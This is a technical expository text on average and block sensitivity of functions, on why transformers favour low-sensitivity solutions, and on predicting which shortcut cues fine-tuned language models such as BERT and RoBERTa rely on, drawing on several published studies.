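s(f, x) = the number of positions i where flipping bit i changes f(x).

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ᴺ strings.

Parity is whether the number of ones in a string is even. Every flip changes the answer, so its average sensitivity is N, the length of the string. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Majority is whether a string has more ones than zeros. With three bits, 110 has a sensitivity of 2, since flipping either 1 changes the majority, and 111 has a sensitivity of 0. Six of the eight strings have a sensitivity of 2 and the other two have 0, so the average is 1.5. In longer strings only near-ties are sensitive, and the average grows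 roughly as √(2N/π). The table gives the values for 101 bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Sensitivity of individual strings |
|---|---|---|
| **Parity** | 101 | 101 for every string |
| **Majority** | about 8 | 51 for 16% of strings, 0 for the rest |
| **First bit** | 1 | 1 for every string |

A function that labels every string by a coin toss has an average sensitivity of about N/2.

### A lower bound on missed changes

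Suppose that the correct labelling has average sensitivity a and a model has average sensitivity b. Some flips change the correct answer but not the model's, and the model misses these. Others change the model's answer but not the correct one, so the model reacts needlessly. Flips that change both answers add equally to a and b, which gives

missed changes − needless reactions = a − b,

where each term is an average per input. The number of needless reactions can't be negative, so a model with b below a misses at least a − b changes per input on average. If the correct answer is the parity of 20 bits and the model's average sensitivity is 5, it misses at least 15 of the 20 label-changing edits. With two labels, exactly half of all missed changes start from an input that the model got right, so at least 7.5 per input also meet the stricter definition of undersensitivity.

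The bound counts missed edits but does not identify them. When the correct answer is the parity of three bits, a model that copies the first bit and one that copies the last both miss exactly two edits per input. The first model ignores edits to the second and third bits, and the other ignores edits to the first and second. The bound can even be zero for a model that misses every edit that changes the correct answer. This happens if the first bit determines the correct answer and the model copies the second, because a and b are then both 1.

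On random bits, a large gap between a and b also lowers ordinary test accuracy. Whenever the model misses a change, it gets one of the two strings right and the other wrong, and each wrong string can belong to at most N such pairs. The error rate is therefore at least (a − b) / 2N, or 37.5% in the 20-bit example. This bound doesn't hold for language, where a test set may contain very few of the edited sentences that a model would get wrong, so an undersensitive model can still score well.

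### How sensitive are language tasks?

Applying the idea to text requires some changes, because most random word replacements produce nonsense and some changes of meaning involve several words at once. Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" in "the doctor visited the lawyer" alters two positions, for example. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore use block sensitivity. They divide an input into non-overlapping blocks of words, replace one block at a time with plausible alternatives, and measure how much the output varies. For an output between −1 and 1,

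bs(f, x) = the largest possible value of Σ Var(f when only block Pᵢ changes),

where the sum runs over the blocks and the maximum is over all ways of dividing the input. A block contributes at most 1, which happens when half of the plausible replacements flip the label completely.

In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing only "gorgeous" adds nothing to the sensitivity, because its likely replacements are also favourable. Only a larger replacement makes the review negative, and the total block sensitivity is 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing any one of three separate blocks can reverse the sentiment, and the block sensitivity is 1.88.

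Hahn and colleagues prove that some simple classifiers can't be very sensitive. Suppose a classifier computes a vector of length at most C for each run of k neighbouring words, averages the vectors, and applies a function whose slope is at most L. Its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k², regardless of input length. For a model that averages word vectors, k = 1.

They then estimated the average block sensitivity of 15 language tasks. They used XLNet, a language model, to generate the replacements and, for most tasks, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to label the results. Sentiment and similar classification tasks had low values, with most inputs below 3. The three highest averages came from RTE (an inference dataset), MRPC (judging whether two sentences are paraphrases) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to).

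The more sensitive a task was, the less a simple model improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation between sensitivity and improvement was −0.71 for a model that averaged word vectors, −0.82 for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time), and −0.05 for RoBERTa, which is pretrained. Pretraining seems to remove most of this effect across tasks, although within one set of film reviews RoBERTa still made more errors on the more sensitive sentences.

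We can't tell from these estimates whether RoBERTa itself is undersensitive, because they treat its answers as correct. If its answer stays the same when the correct one changes, the task looks less sensitive than it is. Hahn and colleagues repeated the calculation with people's labels for some film reviews and RTE examples. RTE was still the more sensitive task, and its estimate was lower with people's labels than with RoBERTa's. But they used the blocks that gave RoBERTa the highest total, so the calculation was unlikely to include edits that changed people's labels but not RoBERTa's.

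Cues in a dataset also complicate the estimate. Hahn and colleagues expect such cues to lower a task's sensitivity. If one sentence of a pair already reveals the label, plausible changes to the other sentence will seldom change the label. A model with low sensitivity would then fit the dataset well, even if the intended task requires much higher sensitivity.

### Transformers and LSTMs on random bits

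Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks on 20-bit strings. When they drew each weight at random between −10 and 10, most of the transformers had sensitivity far below the N/2 of a random function, while the LSTMs tended to have more. With the usual starting weights, both types had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

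The difference remained after training. The researchers gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both types of network until they fitted every example. Both became more sensitive as they learned, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive. Because the labels were random, new strings had no correct answer, so this result shows a bias in the transformers rather than an error.

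Whether the preference helps depends on the task. The parity of 4 chosen bits out of 40 has an average sensitivity of only 4. Given 30,000 examples, transformers learned to classify new strings correctly, whereas LSTMs memorized the examples and did little better than chance on new ones. LSTMs did learn the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers failed to learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success with 4 bits.

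On real text, however, they did not find that transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions. They tested this on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

Transformers can compute parity in principle, so their difficulty with it is not due to a lack of capacity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difficulty to how precisely the parameters must be set.

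Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so in a long input of N bits, changing one bit usually changes the result by only about 1/N. A network that computes parity has to amplify that difference enough to reverse the answer. It can do this with layer normalization, which divides a set of internal values by their spread and so greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is tiny. But a slight change in the parameters can then make the spread much larger, which removes the amplification.

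Their main theorem covers transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input, as in BERT. It requires the width d to be more than 12 times the number of layers L, and the output to stay between −1 and 1. Suppose someone shifts the parameters, apart from the position encodings, by a small random amount ρ. If the input length N first grows without limit and ρ then shrinks to zero, the expected squared change in the output is at least

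lim inf (average sensitivity / 2N) − L · e^(−Ω(d)),

where "lim inf" is the lowest level to which the ratio keeps returning as N grows, and the last term becomes negligible for wide networks. If the output is always exactly −1 or 1, the 2 drops out.

For parity, the bound is close to 1. Any shift, however small, will disrupt the network's answers on long enough inputs, so the solution lies in a very sharp minimum of the loss. For majority and the first bit, the ratio tends to zero, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

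Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found the predicted pattern. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. Transformers could still learn parity at these lengths, and in 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

If training tends to find flat minima, it should favour functions with low sensitivity. To test this, Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 strings of 10 bits at random, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had each transformer label the rest. The resulting labellings were less sensitive than the original, especially when the transformers had seen fewer examples. By the a − b bound, these transformers must have missed some label changes. No learner could have known the unseen labels, but random guessing would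 have kept the sensitivity near its original level. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem, which describes the loss around a solution, does not describe the path that training takes.

### Low sensitivity in networks trained on text

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers with RoBERTa's architecture from scratch on MRPC and on duplicate questions from Quora. They then added random noise to the vector for one token at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped. On MRPC, it flipped for 15% of tokens in the LSTM and 0.2% in the transformer, compared with 9% and 3% on the Quora questions.

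These low figures are not evidence that transformers miss changes in meaning. Adding noise to a vector doesn't replace one word with another, and the measure doesn't depend on whether the correct answer should change. A network that was perfectly sensitive to meaning might also ignore such noise.

The LSTMs responded most to noise near the end of the text, while the transformers responded about equally to noise at every position except a special token at the start that collects information for the classifier. An edit's position alone would therefore help little in predicting whether a transformer ignores it.

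An experiment with artificial data comes closer to such a prediction. Each example contained a decisive token that always matched the label, and common tokens of two kinds, whose majority also matched it. In one version, the decisive token appeared three times and the common tokens were split 3 to 2. Relying on the decisive token was the less sensitive rule, because replacing one token could not change its answer. In the other version, the decisive token appeared once and the common tokens were split 12 to 5, so counting the common tokens was less sensitive. A one-layer attention model used the less sensitive rule both times. When the researchers replaced the decisive token with the opposite one, accuracy fell to 0 in the first version but stayed high in the second.

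Knowing the two rules' sensitivities would have been enough to predict that the second model would ignore that edit. But a preference for large margins predicts the same result, because the winning rule also had the larger net count of tokens in its favour, 3 versus 1 in the first version and 7 versus 1 in the second.

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a weak form of the bias. Any function of bits is a sum of terms that each multiply some of the bits together, and terms with more bits are more sensitive. They prove that terms with fewer bits are learned at least as fast as terms with more, although the theorem only compares terms whose numbers of bits are both even or both odd. The proof replaces the usual attention formula with a linear one and, much like the theory of gradient starvation, assumes a near-linear description of training.

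### Strings where every edit goes unnoticed

Average sensitivity can hide how sensitivity is distributed across strings, as it does for the majority function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study the full sensitivity profile, the number of strings with sensitivity 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N. Strings with sensitivity 0 matter most here, because the network's output stays the same under every single-bit edit to them, including edits that change the correct answer.

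Their main theorem concerns an encoder of width D with L layers whose parameters come at random from a bounded region. Layer normalization normally adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, and the theorem sets ε to 0. With probability 1, the network then has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 once N is large enough. If a correct answer must also clear a fixed margin, almost no choice of parameters can compute a function with fewer such strings on long inputs. Parity has none. The first-bit function has none either, although its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem does not exclude it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a sizeable region of parameters computes it.

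Transformers do learn the first-bit function at moderate lengths, including in the same paper's experiments. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently long inputs. For a network with the width and depth of the smaller standard BERT (768 and 12), the exponent is about 27. There are fewer than N²⁷ strings of N bits until N passes about 200, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs and may apply only to much longer ones.

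The result is stronger when ε is above 0, as it usually is in practice, because the effect of one bit on the output then shrinks in proportion to 1/N for every choice of parameters in the region. On long enough inputs, the network can compute a function with a fixed margin only if the answer is always the same. Since this excludes easy and hard functions alike, it can't explain why some are harder for transformers than others at ordinary input lengths.

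Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions "provably unlearnable", but their proof covers only models with random parameters. To connect this result to trained models, they cite work that links what networks learn to how much of the parameter space fits the data. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

### Noise can make ignoring edits the right choice

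Low sensitivity protects a model from errors in its input. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that a function's output changes is at most p times its average sensitivity. With 101 bits and p at 1%, that chance is 1% for a function that returns the first bit and at most about 8% for majority. For parity it is 43.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In text, a typing error can turn "not" into "now", and a model that ignores this error may also ignore "now" when the writer meant it.

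Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, ask what happens when the noise is in the training data. They labelled each string correctly, then flipped some of its bits before showing it to the network. The best possible predictor for such data gives each noisy string the label that its likely originals most often have. This averaging removes fine detail. For functions chosen at random and large N, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is about

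(N/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)),

which is below the N/2 of the original function whenever p is above 0 and at most 1/2. With 100 bits and a 20% flip rate, it is about 34 instead of 50. The a − b bound then implies that the best predictor for the noisy data, used on clean strings, misses at least about 16 of the 50 needed changes per input. Undersensitivity of this kind comes from the data, and even a learner with no bias towards simplicity would have it.

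Parity and majority (with an odd number of bits) are exceptions because the best predictor on noisy data is the original function. Transformers could learn versions of both that depended on a few bits, even from noisy strings. In 3,200 runs with random functions of a few bits, they generally succeeded only when the best predictor on noisy data was almost the same as the original function.

To separate the effect of the noise from the network's own bias, Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which a much less sensitive alternative was about equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the original function, but only if the reward had about the right strength. This is good evidence that the bias can determine which of two rules a transformer learns when both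 fit the data about equally well. The researchers note that the effects require fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have, and that they tested only independent flips of random bits.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer that can't learn parity in one step may learn it by writing down intermediate results. For the string 1011, it can record after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each result depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Flipping the first bit changes the record to 0, 0, 1, 0. Flipping any one bit still changes the final answer, although no single step is very sensitive.

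A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a model writes out the sequence of states for any such automaton, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, however long the input. In their experiments with parity, the minima remained flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

A bias towards low sensitivity in each step therefore does not limit the sensitivity of the whole computation. But writing out steps helps only if at least one of them records the detail that an edit changes. Otherwise, the final answer will probably stay the same.

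### From bits to sentences

Hahn and Rofin state that their results "do not by themselves have implications for real-world generalization". In their experiments every string of bits is possible and equally likely, whereas most random strings of words are not sentences. Their theorem also matters only if sensitivity keeps growing in proportion to length. Hahn and colleagues found that sensitivity levelled off in longer film reviews and similar texts, so the theorem is no obstacle for such tasks. Sensitivity increased with length for inference and parsing, but they did not establish that it would keep growing in proportion to length indefinitely.

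The theorems of Hahn and Rofin and of Kövér and colleagues also apply to encoders such as BERT. Most current chatbots are decoders, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits.

The argument behind the a − b bound also applies to sentences, because it works for any fixed list of edits. If 4 of 10 edits to a sentence change the correct answer and the model changes its answer after only 1 edit, it has missed at least 3 of the 4. Working out which ones it missed requires knowing what the model's answer depends on.

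## Can we tell in advance which cue a model will use?

Researchers usually find out what a model's answers depend on by testing the finished model. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict this from two quantities available before fine-tuning: how easily the pretrained model can extract each feature, and how often the training data contradict the cue.

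BERT's errors on HANS prompted the study. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, so those representations contained the information needed to avoid the errors.

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two features, a target that always determines the label and a cue that usually accompanies the target in training. In one task, the model had to judge whether a sentence used a word like "ever" grammatically. Such words need a negative context, and the cue was the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" contains a negation word and is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains one but is ungrammatical, so it is a counter-example. The researchers varied the share of counter-examples in the training data from 0% to 50%, and split the rest evenly between sentences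 with both features and sentences with neither. They expected a model to need fewer counter-examples when the target was easy to extract relative to the cue.

### Description length by online coding

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels with the model's help. They chose this over accuracy because the transformers, when trained on one feature at a time, learned nearly all of the targets and cues with at least 90% accuracy, and the differences in accuracy did not predict which feature a model would use.

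*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, known as online or prequential coding, as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the same inputs, starting model and training procedure, but only Alice has the labels. She sends some labels, both train their copies of the model on what she has sent, and she uses the updated model to encode the next ones. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that label. This is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9.

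Here is an invented example with 16 yes-or-no labels, sent in three blocks. For simplicity, the model gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Easy feature: probability | Easy feature: bits | Hard feature: probability | Hard feature: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels 1–4** | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| **Labels 5–8** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| **Labels 9–16** | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
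| **Total** | | 4.7 | | 10.6 |

Sending the labels without a model would take 16 bits. The model might be equally accurate on both features after seeing all 16 labels, but it learns the easy one from fewer examples, so that feature has the shorter description length. Lovering and colleagues divide the cue's description length by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the cue. If the easy feature were the cue and the hard one the target, the ratio would be 4.7 / 10.6, or about 0.45.

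Confident mistakes add many bits to the code, since encoding a correct label takes 6.6 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1%. A model that overfits the first few blocks can therefore do worse than no model at all, as happened with some of Lovering and colleagues' artificial data.

They also let training change all of the model's parameters while they measured description length, so the result reflects both how readily the model learns a feature and how clearly it represented that feature beforehand. It has been less clear whether the result also measures how simple the trained network is, because the code transmits labels rather than parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits the code uses while the model is still learning set an upper limit on one kind of description length for the model's parameters.

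### Twenty tests with grammar

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small LSTM to classify strings of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to extract as the cue, the network stopped making errors once counter-examples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even when counter-examples were common.

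They then used templates to generate 20 datasets of English sentences, covering three grammatical rules and cues such as sentence length, tense or a particular opening word. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 sentences at seven shares of counter-examples and averaged its test scores. The table gives the rank correlation between this average and three measures of description length. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the measure perfectly predicted how the datasets rank by average score.

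| Model | Cue's length divided by target's | Target's length alone | Cue's length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| **RoBERTa** | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| **GPT-2** | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| **T5** | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| **LSTM with GloVe word vectors** | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The ratio predicted the order fairly well for the four transformers. The LSTM, which had pretrained vectors for single words only, could learn just 11 of the 20 tasks, and usually needed 50% counter-examples for those.

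T5 is an exception, because the target's description length alone predicted its scores much better than the ratio did, and the cue's description length predicted them hardly at all. T5 did badly when the target was hard to learn, no matter how easy the cue was, so its results are weak evidence that the two features compete. Lovering and colleagues suspect that T5 needed more data because they fine-tuned it with a classification layer instead of its usual text output.

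The scores are averages over all shares of counter-examples, so these correlations test only the extractability half of the hypothesis. Error rates fell as counter-examples became more common, but the researchers did not fit a formula that combines both factors. They also correlated the ratio with the smallest share of counter-examples at which a model's score was nearly perfect. This correlation was −0.79 for BERT but only −0.29 for GPT-2, and the GPT-2 correlation was not statistically significant.

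The two factors could be combined using the description-length account of Marty and colleagues. In one task on subject-verb agreement, BERT's description length was 181 bits for the target and 12 bits for the cue, an opening word such as "often". A rule based on the target would therefore take 169 more bits to describe than one based on the cue. In a training set of 2,000 sentences, correcting the errors of the cue-based rule would take about 21 bits if 0.1% of the sentences were counter-examples, 142 bits at 1% and 476 bits at 5%. BERT should therefore switch to the target at some rate of counter-examples between 1% and 5%, where the corrections begin to take more than 169 bits. This calculation is rough, but unlike a correlation across 20 datasets, it gives a forecast for a single dataset.

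Part of the correlation may come from the method. Sentences that had the target but not the cue were often impossible to write, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length by training the model to separate sentences with both features from counter-examples. Fine-tuning on data with many counter-examples requires the same distinction, so a model that learns it slowly during the measurement will probably also learn it slowly during fine-tuning.

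The runs without any counter-examples avoid this problem and provide the best evidence for the hypothesis. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models classified counter-examples correctly without having seen any. For example, BERT needed 113 bits to learn whether a verb agreed with its subject (the target) and 305 bits to learn whether it agreed with the nearest noun (the cue).

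Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since some other property of the features could affect both. They suggest testing this by training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether it relies on those features more after fine-tuning.

### When several shortcuts all work

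Real questions often allow more than one shortcut. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that every shortcut they studied answered correctly, then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked. Because the shortcuts were equally reliable in training, reliability could not explain a preference for one of them.

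For extractive questions, whose answer is a stretch of the passage, they compared three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name or date of the right type. Both models used the first-sentence shortcut more than the other two.

For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts: choosing the option that contains the word most strongly linked to the label, and choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. In RACE, a dataset of exam questions, the linked word was "and". Both models relied more on overlap early in training but ended up preferring the single word, so a forecast based on which shortcut they learned first would have been wrong. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that attention lets a transformer detect overlap from the start,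 whereas learning that "and" predicts the label takes hundreds of steps.

Description length better predicted which cue a model would use. The researchers measured it on separate sets of questions where only one shortcut worked. The table gives the results in kilobits, which are comparable only within a dataset because the datasets differ in size.

| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
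| **SQuAD1.1** | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| **NaturalQuestions** | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| **RACE** | Word-label correlation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Word overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| **ReClor** | Word-label correlation | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Word overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

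In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the preferred shortcut had the shortest description length. The relative gap was widest on RACE, where BERT's description length was eight times as long for word overlap as for the single word. Without a model, sending the answers to 3,000 four-option questions would take 2 bits per question. BERT reduced this to about 0.17 bits when the single word gave the answer, but only to about 1.39 bits when overlap did.

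The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD1.1, which preferred answer position even though word matching had the shortest description length. BERT's result on the same dataset fits the pattern only narrowly, since the difference between 4.65 and 4.94 is not much larger than the variation between runs.

The models had apparently learned a mixture of shortcuts. On extractive questions, they relied most on answer position, but they also did better when only word matching or only type matching worked than when no shortcut did. RoBERTa also did better than BERT when none of the shortcuts worked, so it had learned something beyond them. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from pretraining.

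Shinoda and colleagues' method can rank shortcuts, but it can't predict whether a model will use one instead of understanding the passage, because they did not measure the description length of that intended solution.

### Do easier cues need more counter-examples?

Lovering and colleagues found that a model needs more counter-examples to abandon a cue that is easy to extract. Shinoda and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions or 4,000 RACE questions and varied the share of counter-examples. BERT did equally well on counter-examples and on questions where the shortcut worked when the share was 70% for answer position, 80% for the single word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, BERT did better on the shortcut questions at almost every share.

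The two studies probably disagree because they defined success differently. Lovering and colleagues looked for high scores on every kind of sentence, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on two kinds of question. Equal scores are a fair goal only if both kinds of question are equally hard. A question that repeats the passage's wording is likely to be easier for any reader, so a gap in scores could remain even if the model had stopped using the shortcut. An answer in the first sentence need not be easier to find than one in the third, so the gap between those positions could close sooner.

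A model could also reach equal scores by learning the opposite bias. If 70% of the training answers lie outside the first sentence, avoiding that sentence becomes a useful shortcut. This explanation fits what happened when Shinoda and colleagues raised the share of counter-examples past the point where the scores were equal: scores on the shortcut questions fell. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many counter-examples would make a model ignore a cue.

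### Reinforcement learning and prompts

Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training makes highly rewarded text more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis in this setting with GPT-2. The model continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" in a short heading, and the cue was an "A" at the start of the heading. "A movie review:" was therefore a counter-example, because it contained the cue without the target.

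The effect was in the same direction as in Lovering and colleagues' work. When the ratio of description lengths was 0.65, GPT-2 needed 1% counter-examples to earn a high reward on prompts that had only the cue. It needed 5% when the ratio was 0.57, 50% when it was 0.19, and none when the target was much easier to extract than the cue.

The hardest target was whether the number of spaces near the start of the prompt was even, a parity function like those that transformers struggle to learn. Adding many counter-examples stopped GPT-2 from relying on the cue but did not teach it the target. It apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt said, which made it completely undersensitive to the target feature.

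These results come from a handful of tasks with one cue each. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy on prompts with neither the target nor the cue. They repeated the experiment with a larger GPT-2 model, but used the smaller model's description lengths in place of the larger model's. More counter-examples often did not help on prompts that had the target but not the cue.

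Forecasts are harder for in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without any training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) note that extractability does not extend straightforwardly to this setting, and instead measure the models' preferences directly. They gave the models prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. They then tested the models on examples where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

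One study compared the original GPT-3 with a version trained to follow instructions. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length or the final punctuation mark. On MNLI examples where word overlap and entailment gave different labels, the original model followed overlap 69.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 39.2%. The prompts were the same, so a forecast based only on the examples in them would have been wrong for one of the two models.

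Counter-examples also had less effect than in fine-tuning. When half of the 16 examples contradicted the unwanted feature, the original GPT-3 followed the intended feature 52.4% of the time, up from 39.5%, averaged over all tasks except sentiment. In Lovering and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, all four transformers eventually learned the intended feature on all 20 datasets as counter-examples became more common, but they trained on about 2,000 sentences rather than 16.

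More recent studies of language models test only parts of the forecast. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on inference data relied more on a frequency cue than the standard versions did. The researchers judged this from the models' right and wrong answers after fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a measure taken before fine-tuning, but it concerns facts rather than cues. Its researchers sampled many answers from a language model to see whether it ever gave the right identifier for a term used to describe genes, then fine-tuned it on other terms. The model had initially got all 379 terms left out of training wrong, and after fine-tuning it got only 5.8% of them right. It was much more likely to get a term right after fine-tuning if it had occasionally done so during sampling.

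*UNMASK* (2026) shows that predicting which cues a model will use requires measuring the model as well as the data. It selected ten cues from MNLI and tested whether changing them affected the predictions of BERT and one other type of model. Both relied on six of the cues, and BERT alone relied on three more. The largest effects, of 11 to 15 percentage points, came from three versions of word overlap. Both models learned from the same examples, so no one could have predicted from MNLI's statistics alone which three cues only BERT would use.

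## Do these accounts predict which edits a model will ignore?

Knowing which cue a model relies on should help a tester predict which edits it will ignore. The accounts covered so far differ widely in how precise a prediction they allow.

| Account | Edits the model should ignore | Edits the model should notice | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A few decisive words** | those that keep the decisive words, such as "not outdoors" to "not indoors" | those that add or remove a decisive word, even if the meaning stays the same | which words are decisive for a given model |
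| **Gradient starvation** | changes to a feature that nearly always appeared alongside a stronger cue in training | changes to the stronger cue | which cue is stronger, and whether later training made up for the delay |
| **Simplicity bias** | changes to a feature that needs a complex rule, if a simpler rule fits the data about as well | changes to the simplest predictive feature | which measure of simplicity applies to a pretrained model |
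| **Low average sensitivity** | at least a − b label-changing edits per input, if the model's sensitivity b is below the task's sensitivity a | few edits overall | which edits the model ignores |

Only the account based on decisive words predicts which particular edits a model will ignore, and only after someone has identified the words that matter to the model. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias mainly explain how a model came to rely on a cue, so they usually lead to the same prediction for a trained model. A model that ignores the change from "not outdoors" to "not indoors" fits all three accounts.

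Gradient starvation and simplicity bias differ in the earlier calculation with feature values of 3 and 1, where both features were equally simple and always predicted the correct label. Starvation predicts that the model will ignore changes to the weaker feature. Simplicity bias, measured by linear pieces, gives no reason to expect the model to ignore one feature rather than the other.

### Shortcuts found by a grammar

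Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, came closest to testing such forecasts on text. They used a program to find the shortcuts rather than guessing them. They took about 65,000 SNLI examples and, without using the labels, fitted a grammar that generates each premise and hypothesis together. Its rules pair a word in one sentence with a word in the other, such as "man" with "woman", or add or drop a word. They then looked for the patterns that were most informative about the label.

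They trained BERT on the same examples and tested it on new ones that contained each pattern. The table compares its accuracy when the pattern appeared with its usual label and with a different one.

| Pattern (premise / hypothesis) | Usual label | Share of training examples with that label | Accuracy, usual label | Accuracy, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite verbs** (standing / sitting) | contradiction | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
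| **Opposite subjects** (man / woman) | contradiction | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| **Opposite adjectives** (black / white) | contradiction | 76.9% | 91.7% | 71.4% |
| **Added adjective** (– / tall) | neutral | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| **More general subject** (a man / a person) | entailment | 45.7% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| **Definite article** (a / the) | contradiction | 39.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Across the 12 SNLI patterns that Friedman and colleagues tested, the gap in accuracy tended to be larger for patterns that were more reliable in training. The rank correlation works out at about 0.95, so someone with only the training data could have predicted the order of the gaps almost perfectly.

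That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that BERT used the patterns badly. A model that sensibly weighed each pattern against other evidence would also do better when the pattern pointed to the right label, and more so for more reliable patterns. Some of the figures also rest on very few examples. The training set had only 50 counter-examples for opposite verbs, and the set used for testing was a quarter the size of the training set.

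The prediction also depends on how one describes the cue. Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison for opposite subjects using only the word in the hypothesis and ignoring the premise. BERT's accuracy was 88.2% on examples with the cue's usual label and 84.2% on the others, a gap of 4 points instead of 35. A tester with a list of suspicious words would have missed most of the effect, because it came from the relation between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis.

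To test the patterns more directly, the researchers inserted them into examples with a different correct label. One premise was "Two black dogs splash around on the beach", and the researchers changed the hypothesis from saying that the dogs were playing with a ball to saying that they were playing with a white ball. The correct label is neutral, but the pair "black" and "white" suggests contradiction. BERT had classified the original examples correctly, and the researchers counted how often at least one such edit made it switch to the shortcut's label. This happened for 71.1% of the examples edited with opposite adjectives, 45.6% of those with an added adjective and 21.8% of those with a more general subject.

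These error rates support the prediction about which edits change a model's output. Each error is a wrong switch to the shortcut's label, so none of them is an ignored edit. The rates are higher than the rate for a single edit because they count an example as a failure if any of its edits caused an error.

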